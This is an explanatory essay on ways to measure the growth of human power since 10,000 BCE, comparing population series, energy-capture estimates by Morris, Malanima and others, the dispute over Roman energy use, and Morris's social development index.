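# Measuring the growth of human power over the Holocene

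## What it means to measure human power

Human power is people's capacity to change the world around them and to prevail over other people and other species. At the end of the last ice age, a few million foragers had little of it. Their descendants, whose brains have changed little, dominate the land and can destroy a city in minutes. Historians, ecologists and archaeologists have tried to measure this growth, and people cite it as a precedent when arguing about whether AI systems could come to dominate humans.

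Different measures of human power give very different but compatible figures for its growth over the past 12,000 years. *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years* (Ellis, Gauthier and colleagues, 2021) reports that people already inhabited 72.5 percent of the Earth's land in 10,000 BCE. They now inhabit or intensively use about 81 percent, so by that measure human reach has grown by little more than a tenth. Over the same period, energy use per person has risen roughly twelvefold and the population about 1,900-fold, so total energy use has risen more than 20,000-fold.

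### The Holocene and two kinds of power

The Holocene is the warm geological period that began about 11,700 years ago, after the last ice age. The International Commission on Stratigraphy's *GSSP for Holocene Stage* places its start at a depth of 1,492.45 meters in an ice core from central Greenland, where a shift in the ice's hydrogen chemistry within about three years marks the end of the last cold episode. *Formal definition and dating of the GSSP* (Walker, Johnsen and colleagues, 2009) dates this point to 11,700 years before AD 2000 by counting annual layers of ice. The commission puts the counting uncertainty at 69 years. Estimates of how many people were alive then are far less precise. Population tables usually start at 10,000 BCE, some three centuries before the formal boundary.

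"Power" has two meanings that a measure can easily confuse. Power to act is the capacity to bring about physical results, whoever else is present. Power over others is the capacity to decide what happens to other agents or species, even against their resistance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces the long history of both meanings in political theory. Thomas Hobbes described power as a person's present means of obtaining some future good. The sociologist Max Weber defined it as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. Some theorists treat power over others as one form of power to act, while others, including Hanna Pitkin, regard the two as separate concepts. Weber was writing about people, but the idea extends fairly easily to animals. For example, people largely decide where wolves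 may live, even though wolves resist.

Whichever side of that dispute is right, the two kinds of power can move in opposite directions. Suppose two rival societies each use 100 units of energy a year, and then one increases its use to 200 units and the other to 300. The first society can now plow, heat and build about twice as much as before, so its power to act has grown. But it used to match its rival and now has only two thirds of its rival's energy, so it would be in a weaker position than before if the two fought.

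A group's power over others can also grow without any gain in its power to act, if the others weaken. Ellis and colleagues describe how colonialism and disease dramatically reduced the population across Latin America and the Caribbean from around 1500. That fall would have raised the invaders' relative power even if their ships and weapons had never improved.

### Four choices in every measure

The choice between measuring power per person and in total often makes the largest difference to the result. If a population grows from 10 people to 1,000 while each person's energy use rises from 5 units to 10, energy use per person doubles, but total use rises 200-fold, from 50 units to 10,000. The figure per person better shows what an individual can do in a day, while the total better shows humanity's effect on a forest or a river.

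A measure must also cover either the whole world or only the leading region, meaning the most developed area at a given date. Suppose ten regions with equal populations all start at 10 units of energy per person, and one reaches 100 units while the other nine reach 20. The leading region has grown tenfold, but the world average has grown less than threefold, from 10 to 28. The world average doesn't show what a conquered people faced, which depended on the power of their conqueror. But a series that follows the leading region can jump from one place to another, so that it compares two different societies and leaves out what happened to everyone else.

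Human power can be measured in absolute amounts or as a share of a total. If people take 2 units of a fixed stock of 100 and later take 40, the rise is 20-fold whether one reports units or percentages. But a share cannot exceed 100 percent, so from 40 percent it can grow only another 2.5-fold. The share of land that is inhabited has barely changed since 10,000 BCE because it was already near its ceiling then. A share also shows how much remains for everyone else, so it bears more directly on power over others than an amount does.

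Capacity and actual use can differ greatly. An army that owns 1,000 shells and fires 10 of them in one year and 500 in the next has used 50 times as much force in the second year with the same arsenal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Steven Lukes at first emphasized the exercise of power over people and later defined power as a potential that its holder may never realize. Under the later definition, the army's power lies in its arsenal, and firing the shells is only evidence of that power. Unused capacity is hard for historians to measure because it often leaves no traces, whereas use leaves traces such as burned layers in a ruined town.

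Measuring a single quantity such as energy involves four choices with two options each, so it can yield up to sixteen different series. Two authors who both write that human power "grew a hundredfold" may therefore mean different things.

### Growth factors, doublings and logarithmic scales

A growth factor is the later value of a measure divided by the earlier one, so a rise from 5 to 50 is a growth factor of 10. When two quantities multiply to give a third, their growth factors multiply too. A twelvefold rise in energy per person and a 1,900-fold rise in population therefore produce a rise of more than 20,000-fold in total energy.

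Factors of that size are easier to compare as doublings. If *G* is the growth factor and *n* the number of doublings, then *G* = 2ⁿ, or *n* = log₂ *G*. A growth factor of 8 is three doublings, a factor of 10 is about 3.3, and the growth of world population is about 10.9. Multiplying growth factors is equivalent to adding their doublings, so 3.6 doublings of energy per person and 10.9 of population make 14.5 doublings of total energy.

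A logarithmic scale gives every doubling the same height on a chart. On an ordinary chart of world population from 10,000 BCE to today, drawn one meter tall, the first point is half a millimeter above the base and the year 1700 is at 7 centimeters, so nearly all the growth seems to belong to the last three centuries. On a logarithmic chart of the same height, with a scale that starts at the first point, 1700 is at 65 centimeters, about two thirds of the way up. The ordinary chart is right for measuring how many people the world gained, and the logarithmic chart for measuring how many times the population multiplied.

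Growth factors and doublings are undefined for a quantity that starts at zero, such as the number of nuclear weapons since 10,000 BCE. A very small starting value causes a milder problem, because a slight error in it changes the growth factor greatly.

### World population and how well anyone knows it

Estimates of total energy use and the combined weight of all humans both depend on population estimates, so errors in population carry over to both. The most widely used long population series is HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, which Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017) describe in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*. The table compares HYDE with the lowest and highest figures that the U.S. Census Bureau collected from earlier authors. The last row comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026), which projects the total from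 older national data. The doubling times are calculated from the best estimates.

| Year | Best estimate (millions) | Range in Klein Goldewijk and colleagues | Range collected by the U.S. Census Bureau | Years per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4.4 | near 0 to 8.9 | 1 to 10 | – |
| 5000 BCE | 19 | 2 to 36 | 5 to 20 | 2,400 |
| 1 CE | 232 | 58 to 406 | 170 to 400 | 1,400 |
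| 1000 | 323 | 176 to 568 | 254 to 345 | 2,100 |
| 1700 | 592 | 444 to 740 | 600 to 679 | 800 |
| 1800 | 943 | 802 to 1,086 | 813 to 1,125 | 150 |
| 1900 | 1,643 | 1,561 to 1,725 | 1,550 to 1,762 | 125 |
| 1950 | 2,531 | – | 2,400 to 2,558 | 80 |
| 2000 | 6,113 | 1 percent either way | – | 39 |
| 2026 | 8,200 | – | – | 61 |

Population figures after 1950 rest on United Nations data, and earlier ones are much less reliable. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, describes three ways to estimate the earlier figures. Geneticists can date mutations in living people and infer when populations grew or shrank. Archaeologists can estimate population from the amount of bones, tools and pots found, assuming that more people leave more of them, but some deposits vanish with time and many things besides population affect how much a society leaves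 behind. Newberry judges that neither method can yet support world population estimates across many millennia, so nearly all published series rely on the third method, educated guesswork.

Much of the guesswork goes back to one book, the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. For the period before 10,000 BCE, they reasoned partly from the density of living gorillas. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, worked out how McEvedy and Jones filled in later periods. They worked backward from the first modern census, often using round numbers. For example, they have Austria gaining 250,000 people every fifty years from 1650 to 1800. They gave about 35 percent of countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. Where they had no figures, they judged how many people a given kind of economy could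 support.

The narrow parts of the Census Bureau's range are less reassuring than they look, because the authors it includes borrowed from one another, and McEvedy and Jones adjusted their work toward earlier totals. Guinnane concludes that the estimates agree largely for these reasons. McEvedy and Jones also preferred a low figure for the year 1 because it fitted a smoothly rising exponential curve, so any smooth growth in their early figures at least partly reflects their own assumption. HYDE has the same problem, since Newberry judges it essentially identical to McEvedy and Jones apart from better recent data and some regional additions. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues set wide error bands, 75 percent either way in 1 CE and 95 percent in 10,000 BCE, and say that these rest partly on their own judgment.

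The early figures may be too low in places. Ellis and colleagues, who used HYDE for their maps, found that it leaves nearly half of North America and the Near East empty in 10,000 BCE, which contradicts much of the evidence for early settlement there. Later versions have improved some inputs. The Dutch Colonial Environmental History Network's *Datasets* page lists HYDE 3.5, from 2025, which draws on radiocarbon evidence, but that evidence is about when farming began rather than how many people there were.

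Even a tenfold disagreement about the population in 10,000 BCE leaves the broad size of the rise intact. The population has since grown 820-fold (9.7 doublings) if 10 million people were alive then, or 8,200-fold (13.0 doublings) if 1 million were. The speedup is even more certain after 1700, when the error bands are small and the doubling time drops from centuries to decades. Newberry cites genetic research that gives some independent support for a speedup at the beginning of farming. It found a fivefold increase in the rate of population growth compared with earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. These series mostly can't show what happened from one century to the next before about 1500.

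### What a good measure must do

A measure of human power over 11,000 years should mean the same thing at the start of the period as at the end. Population meets this standard because a person in 10,000 BCE counts as much as a person today. Patents, warheads and steel output are unsuitable because they did not exist for most of the period.

A measure of human power should also rest on evidence about the thing it claims to measure. The economist Bradford De Long produced a series for income per person that goes back a million years. According to Newberry, De Long correlated population with income in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, then used the correlation to infer earlier incomes. The population figures came from a compilation that relied mainly on McEvedy and Jones, who had often guessed population from the state of the economy. The reasoning for early periods is therefore nearly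 circular, and the income series adds little to the population series.

A measure of human power should also track the kind of power in question. Population does this poorly because it counts a thousand farmers with hand tools the same as a thousand people with tractors and aircraft. Inhabited land is a worse measure, because foragers spread over most of the continents long before they could clear the land. The common measures are energy capture, Ian Morris's social development index, the human share of plant growth, the weight of humans and livestock relative to that of wild mammals, and destructive capacity. Each does better on one of these requirements but worse on another. Energy capture arguably has the most constant definition, since a kilocalorie is the same quantity whether it comes from a forager's fire or a power station, although how many kilocalories a forager used is a separate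 question of evidence.

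## Energy capture per person and in total

Energy capture is all the energy people take from their surroundings as food, fuel and raw materials, usually measured in kilocalories (kcal, the "calories" on food labels) per person per day. The best-known long series is from the historian Ian Morris's *Social Development* (2010). Morris counts the food people eat and the feed they give to animals kept for work or meat. He also counts fuel for cooking, heating, kilns and machines, including wind, falling water and nuclear power, and the energy in materials for houses, clothes, pots and tools.

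The human body limits how much food energy a person can consume. People who eat much less than 2,000 kcal a day for long can't work and die early, and people who eat much more than 3,000 become obese and also tend to die early. The energy used to produce their food can rise further, since it takes about ten calories of feed to produce one calorie of meat. A modern diet rich in meat represents about 10,000 kcal a day. Non-food energy use has no such limit. The simplest tropical foragers use as little as 4,000 to 5,000 kcal a day in all, including food, while the average American in 2000 used 230,000, nearly all of it non-food.

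When harvests improved, populations usually grew until the extra food was gone. Better houses, tools and hearths weren't used up in this way, so non-food energy could build up over millennia even while diets stayed poor. The economist Gregory Clark has written that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BCE. Morris replies that such claims are based only on food.

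### Cook's estimates and Morris's series

Most world historians start from a diagram that the geoscientist Earl Cook published in *Scientific American* in 1971. Cook gave rough figures for six kinds of society, from "proto-humans" to the rich countries of his own day. He put early farmers in southwest Asia around 5000 BCE at 12,000 kcal per person per day, northwest Europeans around 1400 at 26,000, and western Europeans around 1860 at 77,000. He named no sources, so nobody can check how he reached these figures.

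Morris took Cook's figures as a first approximation and adjusted them to fit other evidence. He followed the leading region of the West, which moved several times, and the leading region of the East, which was in China until the nineteenth century and in Japan by 1900.

| Year | Western leading region | West (kcal per person per day) | East (kcal per person per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | Southwest Asia | 5,000 | 4,000 |
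| 5000 BCE | Southwest Asia | 8,000 | 6,500 |
| 3000 BCE | Egypt and Iraq | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| 1300 BCE | Eastern Mediterranean | 21,500 | 16,000 |
| 1000 BCE | Eastern Mediterranean | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| 1 CE | Roman Italy | 31,000 | 27,000 |
| 700 | Egypt, Syria and Iraq | 25,000 | 27,000 |
| 1200 | Eastern Mediterranean | 26,500 | 30,500 |
| 1800 | Britain | 38,000 | 36,000 |
| 1900 | Northwest Europe and northeast United States | 92,000 | 49,000 |
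| 2000 | United States | 230,000 | 104,000 |

The Western figure grew 46-fold, or about 5.5 doublings, between 10,000 BCE and 2000 CE, and the Eastern figure grew 26-fold. Both series stalled for well over a thousand years near 30,000 kcal, which Morris regards as the limit for a society without fossil fuels.

Multiplying kilocalories per day by 4,187 (the joules in a kilocalorie) and dividing by 86,400 (the seconds in a day) gives watts. The 5,000 kcal per person per day of 10,000 BCE comes to 242 watts, about the same as four 60-watt light bulbs running continuously. The 230,000 kcal of 2000 CE comes to about 11,100 watts, or roughly eleven 1,000-watt electric heaters.

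Only the figures for 2000 rest on good statistics. For 1700, Morris started with Cook's unsourced figure of 26,000 kcal for 1400 and raised it by about a quarter, to 32,000, judging from wages, houses and household goods. For 5000 BCE, he rejected Cook's 12,000 kcal as too high. At the growth rate it implies, energy capture would have reached 15,500 kcal by 3500 BCE. Morris thinks it then almost doubled by 1200 BCE, which would have brought the eastern Mediterranean to about 30,000 kcal, almost as much as Rome at its height. He found that very improbable, but his argument works only if the near-doubling and his Roman figure are both right. He also assumed a rise of 1,000 kcal between 14,000 and 10,800 BCE, for which he says he has no firm basis.

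Morris nevertheless thinks that systematic errors in the series are probably below 20 percent, partly because each figure constrains the others. For example, lowering the figure for 1400 to 20,000 would make late medieval Europe no better at capturing energy than the Bronze Age. One could then lower the Bronze Age figure too, but that would make it hard to explain why houses at Ur around 1500 BCE were so much more substantial than the dwellings of 12,000 BCE. This argument gives good support for the ranking of societies by energy use but little for the amounts they used. If Morris allowed too much firewood for every farming society, all the figures between the first farmers and the steam engine would be too high, but their order would stay the same.

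### How much energy the Romans used

Roman Italy is the best place to test the level of the series, because historians have estimated it there from wages, economic output and archaeology. The results differ by a factor of about seven.

The historian Walter Scheidel calculated how much wheat a day's pay could buy. A liter of wheat holds 2,574 kcal, so a wage that bought ten liters was worth 25,740 kcal. Wages ranged from 15,500 kcal to more than 43,000 in the city of Rome, and from 12,000 to 30,000 in Pompeii. The average is about 25,000, but Scheidel warned against putting much confidence in it. The data cover only a few occupations, and most people probably worked on family farms or in family firms and earned no wage. Estimates from a later source, the price edict that the emperor Diocletian issued in 301, show how fragile the method is. Scheidel derived a daily wage of 9,376 kcal from the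 edict, while the economic historian Robert Allen derived one of less than 2,000, too little to live on.

A day's wage also differs from an amount per person per day. If a laborer earned 25,000 kcal on each of 220 workdays, the average over the whole year would be about 15,000 kcal per day, or 7,500 per person if the wage supported two people. Other earnings and home-grown food would raise that figure by an unknown amount.

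Estimates of economic output are much lower. Historians start with the minimum food people needed, add a percentage for everything else, and express the result in wheat. For the whole empire, Keith Hopkins's figures come to about 4,400 kcal per person per day, and those of Raymond Goldsmith and Angus Maddison to about 7,600. Scheidel and Steven Friesen's estimate of 10,710 kcal for each of 220 workdays averages about 6,460 per day over the whole year. Italy was richer than the provinces because taxes and tribute flowed into it. Maddison put its income two thirds above the rest of the empire's, which would give Italians about 12,700 kcal.

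The archaeologist Andrew Wilson (2014) is unconvinced by any attempt to calculate Roman output per person. Historians still disagree about whether the empire had 55 million or 100 million people, and Wilson considers wheat equivalents largely misleading. His criticism weakens the low estimates, but it applies equally to the wages that Scheidel converted into wheat.

Morris objected mainly to the percentage these historians added for non-food energy. Hopkins added 33 percent and Goldsmith 75 percent, whereas Cook's figures for late medieval Europe imply more than 300 percent. Morris used archaeological evidence to estimate where Rome belonged. Typical Roman houses were even larger than those of classical Greece, for which he had already estimated 20,000 to 25,000 kcal. Shipwrecks and lead pollution, rough signs of trade and metalworking, peaked between about 100 BCE and 200 CE. One garbage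 dump in Rome, Monte Testaccio, holds the remains of 25 million olive oil pots. Morris concluded that the right addition was "more like 400 percent", which would divide his total of 31,000 kcal into about 6,200 kcal of food and feed and 24,800 of everything else.

These finds are good evidence that Romans consumed more than the people before and after them, but none of them measures consumption in kilocalories, so they are poor evidence of how much. *Approaching the Roman Economy* warns that even the direction of change can be ambiguous. Signs of a growing population, for example, suggest growing output only if consumption per person did not fall at the same time.

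The energy historian Vaclav Smil reached a far lower figure in *Why America Is Not a New Rome* (2010). He judged that Americans use thirty to fifty times as much energy as Romans did, which puts the Romans at 4,600 to 7,700 kcal. He assumed that each Roman used only 180 to 200 kilograms of wood a year. Morris answered that this would put Rome level with some of the simplest farming societies on record or, at the lower end, with foragers. He also pointed out that Smil had earlier estimated 21,700 to 43,400 kcal of wood and other plant fuel per person for northwest Europe and North America in the eighteenth century. But those places are colder than Italy, so their people needed more heating.

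A third view, from Paolo Malanima's *Energy Consumption in the Roman World* (2013), is that Romans used about as much energy per person as every other farming society between the fifth millennium BCE and the nineteenth century. For western Europe in 1820, Malanima's *World Energy Consumption* (2022) gives 2,486 kcal per person per day from food, 5,511 from firewood and 2,160 from fodder for working animals, totalling about 10,200 kcal excluding coal. If Romans used a similar amount, Morris's estimate is about three times too high.

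| Estimate | What it covers | Kcal per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Hopkins, output | Whole empire | 4,400 |
| Smil, comparison with the United States | Romans in general | 4,600 to 7,700 |
| Scheidel and Friesen, output | Whole empire | 6,460 |
| Maddison, output | Italy only | 12,700 |
| Malanima, if Rome resembled western Europe in 1820 | Farming societies | about 10,000 |
| Scheidel, wages | Rome and Pompeii | 25,000 per worker per workday |
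| Morris, archaeology and comparison | Italy only | 31,000 |

Morris's and Malanima's estimates differ partly because Malanima leaves out raw materials and the feed of animals raised for meat. But raw materials can hardly explain most of the gap. With firewood at Malanima's 5,500 kcal, they would have to supply more than 19,000 kcal per person per day. That is the energy in 6.5 kilograms of wood, or more than two tons a year for every Roman. Morris's own figures for Greek houses suggest a much smaller amount. He estimated that an average house cost the same as food containing 15 to 30 million kcal and lasted perhaps 30 years, which is 1,375 to 2,750 kcal a day for the household. If five people lived there, each person's share was at most 550 kcal a day.

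The true Roman figure was therefore probably well below 31,000, though above the lowest of the rival estimates. The dispute does not affect the 46-fold rise from 10,000 BCE to 2000, which depends only on the first and last figures, but it does affect how much of that rise had happened by Roman times. Energy capture had risen sixfold by then according to Morris, but had only about doubled if Malanima is right.

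### World averages and total energy use

Most people lived outside the leading regions, and Malanima estimates that the world average was no more than 10,000 kcal per person per day in 1800–20 and reached 57,000 in 2016. In 2016 people in the United States and Canada used about 200,000 kcal each, western Europeans more than 100,000, and Africans 22,000 to 23,000. When everyone relied on wood and muscle, differences between regions were modest and depended mainly on climate. Fossil fuels widened them until the eve of the First World War, when European empires were also near their greatest extent.

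The early world average is uncertain because most of it comes from firewood, which few people recorded. Malanima gives 5,487 kcal of firewood per person a day in 1820, or about two kilograms of wood. Another energy historian, Victor Court, gives 12,972. Court's figures bring the world average to about 17,000 kcal, compared with Malanima's 9,500 before adding coal. Malanima had no data for most regions before 1850, so he assumed that they burned as much wood per person in 1820 as in 1850. Even for 2000, the United Nations food agency's estimate of world firewood use is 30 percent below the academic estimate that Malanima prefers. Energy use per person has risen about sixfold since 1820 by Malanima's figures and less than fourfold by Court's.

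Any estimate of total energy use has to start from the world average per person. Multiplying the American figure for 2000 by that year's world population would give more than three times the energy the world uses today. In 10,000 BCE, 4.4 million foragers used 242 watts each, or about 1.1 gigawatts in total, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. By 1820, about a billion people used some 480 gigawatts.

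According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, world energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, up 1.7 percent from 2024 (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). That averages 19,000 gigawatts, or about 48,000 kcal per person per day. Energy statistics leave out food and fodder, which add another 3,600 kcal. The rest of the difference from Malanima's figure of 57,000 probably comes from firewood and different ways of counting electricity.

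By these figures, world energy use per person has risen 10- to 14-fold since 10,000 BCE, depending on whether foragers used 4,000 or 5,000 kcal and on which modern figure is used. Total use has risen roughly 19,000- to 27,000-fold. The estimate of the early population is a larger source of error in that total than any of the energy estimates.

Population growth also explains most of the recent increase in energy use. Energy use has grown sixfold since the early 1950s, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*. The population has roughly tripled in that time, so energy use per person has not quite doubled.

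Total energy use has grown so large that people used more energy in the 70 years after 1950 than in the preceding 11,700 years, mostly by burning fossil fuels. This finding comes from a study led by the geologist Jaia Syvitski, described in CU Boulder's *Unprecedented energy use since 1950 has transformed our planetary environment* (2020).

Population figures allow a rough check of this result. People lived a total of about 1.4 trillion person-years from 10,000 BCE to 1950 and 0.34 trillion from 1950 to 2020, so the result holds only if the average person used more than four times as much energy after 1950 as before. World use per person was about 57,000 kcal a day near the end of the later period and lower at its start, so the earlier average would have to be below about 14,000. Malanima's figure of 10,000 or less for farming societies is consistent with that. Court's 17,000 probably isn't,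 if people in earlier centuries burned as much wood as he thinks they did in 1820. The result is therefore less certain than it sounds, but the two totals are at least close, even though one period lasted 70 years and the other 11,700.

### Waste, efficiency and falling energy use

Energy capture measures the energy that goes into a fire, an engine or an animal. Specialists call this primary energy, and they call the heat, light and motion that people get from it useful energy. An early nineteenth-century steam engine turned about 1 percent of the energy in its coal into motion, but Malanima counts all of the coal's energy. He also counts all the energy in food, though bodies turn only about 15 percent of it into mechanical work.

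Smil (2017), in *Energy and Civilization*, estimates that the average share of the world's primary energy converted to useful energy rose from at most 20 percent in 1900 to more than 35 percent in 1950 and 50 percent in 2015. If a society's primary energy per person rises 2.5-fold while this share goes from 20 to 50 percent, its useful energy per person rises 6.25-fold. Energy capture would then understate the growth factor in what people can do by more than half. The size of the correction depends on which losses one counts. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* reports that fossil fuels supplied 86 percent of primary energy in 2025 but that about two thirds of their energy was lost in combustion, which implies an efficiency of about one third for fossil fuels, lower than Smil's overall average of 50 percent.

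Efficiency rose before coal as well. Smil reports that an eighteenth-century blast furnace needed less than a tenth of the charcoal per ton of iron that an early medieval furnace did. A region could therefore have made the same amount of iron with 90 percent less furnace fuel, reducing its energy capture without losing any power to act. A heavy nineteenth-century horse with iron shoes, a collar harness and a light wagon on a hard road could pull 20 times the load that its smaller ancestor could pull through mud in a wooden cart. The larger horse ate more, but far less than 20 times as much.

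Waste can make energy capture per person overstate power. By Malanima's figures, North Americans used about 71,000 kcal per person per day in 1820, of which 62,000 came from firewood. That was seven times as much as western Europeans used, leaving coal aside, and nearly twice Morris's figure for Britain in 1800. North America had cold winters and plenty of trees. An American farmer was not seven times as powerful as a Dutch one, but ranking regions by energy per person alone would put the American frontier ahead of industrial Britain. Diet can also inflate the measure, since replacing 500 kcal of bread with 500 kcal of beef adds about 4,500 kcal to a person's energy capture, nearly as much as a forager's entire use, without making that person more powerful.

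The way statisticians count electricity can also make measured energy use rise or fall when the amount of electricity supplied has not changed. A coal plant with an efficiency of 38 percent burns 263 units of coal to produce 100 units of electricity. If solar panels replace it and produce the same 100 units, some statisticians record only the electricity, so measured energy use falls from 263 to 100. The oil company BP, which used to publish the Statistical Review, recorded the fuel that a fossil plant would have burned, which leaves the figure at 263. Malanima divides solar electricity by an assumed efficiency of 25 percent, so the figure rises to 400.

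This matters for rich societies whose energy use per person is falling. Malanima's 200,000 kcal for the United States and Canada in 2016 is lower than Morris's 230,000 for the United States in 2000, but they count different things and different countries, so the comparison is weak evidence of a decline. If a country did go from 230,000 to 200,000 while its efficiency rose from 40 to 50 percent, its useful energy would grow from 92,000 to 100,000 kcal per person. Measured by energy capture, the country would seem to have lost 13 percent of its power, even though its people could heat, light and move more than before.

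The relationship between energy use and economic output has changed in a similar way. Malanima found that between 1820 and 1913, each 1 percent increase in energy use went with a 1 percent increase in output. According to Rice University, however, the world economy has grown fourteenfold since the early 1950s, while energy use has grown sixfold. Energy capture was therefore a fairly good guide to economic growth in the nineteenth century, but has understated it since the early 1950s.

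Energy capture measures a society's power to act, but it is a poor guide to its power over others. Malanima excludes the energy in weapons, from gunpowder to nuclear bombs, and even a perfect count would leave out the strength of a society's rivals. Morris estimates that people in northern China captured well over 40,000 kcal a day per person in 1900, more than people in Britain had a century earlier, when Britain was the leading region of the West. Yet foreign troops occupied Beijing that August. Several of the occupying forces came from countries in or near the West's leading region, which by then captured 92,000 kcal a day per person.

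## Morris's social development index and other composite scores

Energy capture does not measure how well a society organizes its people, fights and handles information. Morris tried to include these abilities in his social development index, which gives one score to the leading region of the West and another to the leading region of the East at dates from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE.

Morris defines social development as the technical, organizational and cultural accomplishments that let people feed, clothe and house themselves, raise children, make sense of the world and settle disputes in their communities. It also includes gaining power at other communities' expense and resisting communities that try to do the same. The definition combines power to act with power over others, and a society can earn points for either.

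The historian Kenneth Pomeranz (2011), in *How Big Should Historians Think?*, argued that "power" would be a more accurate name for what Morris measures. A society can have a large impact on its environment just by destroying things, but real control has to last. The name also matters morally, because calling a society less "developed" can make its destruction sound inevitable or even benign, which calling it less powerful does not. Morris insists that a high score does not mean people are worthier, cleverer or happier. If Pomeranz is right, the index suits a history of human power better than its name suggests.

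### How Morris scores a society

Morris took his approach from the United Nations' Human Development Index, which rates countries by life expectancy, education and income. He looked for the smallest set of measurable traits that would cover his definition of social development, and he set six criteria for them. Each trait must be relevant to social development and independent of culture, which rules out judgments about art or literature. It must also be independent of the other traits, so an index that already counts population and total wealth should not add wealth per person. There must be enough evidence to measure the trait, experts must more or less agree on what that evidence shows, and the data must be reasonably convenient to collect.

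Morris chose four traits: energy capture per person, organization, war-making capacity and information technology. They meet the criterion of independence only loosely, since he calls the last three ways of using energy. He considered dropping those three and found that energy alone gives a graph of much the same shape. In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (2022), he still held that every definition of prosperity seems to rest ultimately on energy. He kept the other traits because they diverged from energy capture in the twentieth century. By his estimates, the largest city quadrupled in size over that century, war-making capacity rose fiftyfold and information technology about eightyfold, while energy capture per person little more than doubled.

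A society's score for each of the four traits is 250 × *x* / *m*, where *x* is its value for that trait and *m* is the highest value any region had in 2000. The highest possible total for 2000 is therefore 1,000. The West led in three traits that year and the East in organization, so neither reached 1,000. The West scored 906.37 and the East 564.83. Scores can pass 1,000 after 2000, and Morris expected both regions to reach at least 5,000 by 2100.

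In a 2013 talk on *The Measure of Civilization*, Morris said he gave the traits equal weight because he had no particular reason to favor any of them. The anthropologist Raoul Naroll had given the same reason for an index he published in 1956. Morris added that even a good reason for unequal weights in one period might not apply thousands of years earlier or later.

Morris measures organization by the population of the largest city, which in 2000 was Tokyo. In his talk he gave Tokyo 26.7 million people, so one point represents 26.7 million divided by 250, or 106,800 people. Rome had about a million inhabitants in 1 CE, so it scores 1,000,000 / 106,800 = 9.36 points. New York, with 16.7 million in 2000, scores 156.37. The smallest score Morris records is 0.01, or about 1,000 people, so organization scores zero in the West before about 7500 BCE.

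Morris uses city size because governing, feeding and supplying a huge city takes organization. From the earliest written records until the twentieth century, the largest city in the world was always an administrative center. In 2000, Beijing was only the 24th largest city and Washington was not among the top 30. City size is far more volatile than energy capture. Between 200 and 700 CE, the largest city in the West shrank by more than 85 percent, while energy capture fell by less than 20 percent. Morris attributes this difference to energy thresholds. He estimates that cities of 100,000 people appeared once a society captured a little over 20,000 kcal per person per day, and cities of 500,000 to a million at around 27,000. A modest loss of energy could therefore make a huge city impossible to sustain.

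Pomeranz doubts that the size of the largest city is a better measure of social organization than the share of people who live in towns. The largest city hardly grew between the first century and 1800, and may have shrunk, while the urban share of the population clearly rose in both East and West. Morris gives the West 9.36 points for Rome in 1 CE and 8.43 for London in 1800, which implies that Europe had become slightly less organized. Thomas Currie (2014), in *Developing Scales of Development*, considers the city data the most objective and best measured part of the index, but he noticed that Morris places the West's leading region in western Europe in 1500 and 1600 while taking its city scores from Cairo and Constantinople.

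Morris scores information technology by multiplying the share of people who could use the tools of their time by the power of those tools. He sorts adult men into three levels of skill. Each 1 percent of men who can read or write connected prose, or use more advanced mathematics, counts for 0.5 skill points. Each 1 percent who can manage a simple sentence or ordinary arithmetic counts for 0.25, and each 1 percent who can only write a name or do very simple sums counts for 0.15. He estimates women's skills as a fraction of men's and adds them to the total. For the United States in 2000, he puts everyone at the top level, which gives 50 skill points for men and 50 for women.

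The multiplier for tools is 2.5 for American electronic media in 2000, 0.05 for Western electrical media in 1900, and 0.01 for all pre-electrical technology. The United States in 2000 therefore scores 100 × 2.5 = 250. In Japan in 1900, perhaps 85 percent of boys and 25 percent of girls had at least some skills, but most of the technology was still pre-electrical, so the score is 30 × 0.01 = 0.3. Printing has no multiplier of its own, because Morris thinks it mainly made written material cheaper and more plentiful. Speech is not counted, so every society without writing or written numbers scores zero.

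Morris chose the multipliers by judging that the capacity of media grew about fivefold in the nineteenth century and fiftyfold in the twentieth. Other methods would give very different results. For example, he describes Moore's Law as a doubling every 18 months in the cost-effectiveness of storing and retrieving information. Following it would make the Western score for 2000 more than a billion times the score for 1950, and information technology would already be too small to measure in 1970. Morris thought this a ridiculous result for the age of the first moon landing.

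Morris's scores do not always match the formula. For the Near East between about 2200 and 500 BCE, he supposes that 1 percent of men had mastered a body of literature, 2 percent could keep official records, and 1 to 2 percent could write their names and do the sums their crafts required. If these groups had full, medium and basic skills respectively, the formula gives at most 1.3 skill points, or 0.013 points on the index. Morris assigns 0.02, which fits only if the record keepers also count as fully skilled.

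### What adding the four scores does

Energy contributes most of the total score at most earlier dates, even though the traits have equal maximum scores in 2000. In 1 CE, energy supplies 33.78 of the West's 43.30 points, or 78 percent. Before the first towns, it supplies all of the West's points. Currie found that energy generally contributes 75 percent or more of the total, and Pomeranz put its share at 75 to 90 percent for most dates before the industrial revolution.

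Energy dominates the early totals because it has grown least. By Morris's figures, a Roman used about an eighth as much energy as an American did in 2000, so Rome gets about an eighth of the 250 points for energy. But its army had a tiny fraction of the destructive power of modern forces, so Rome gets only 0.12 points for war-making. Doubling Roman literacy would have raised the total by 0.04 points, as much as if every Roman had used another 37 kcal a day, the energy in about half a slice of bread. Doubling the army's power would have raised the total as much as another 110 kcal or so per person a day. Pomeranz asks whether doubling literacy would have made so little difference to how well a pre-industrial state could govern its frontiers, motivate its soldiers or coordinate complex work.

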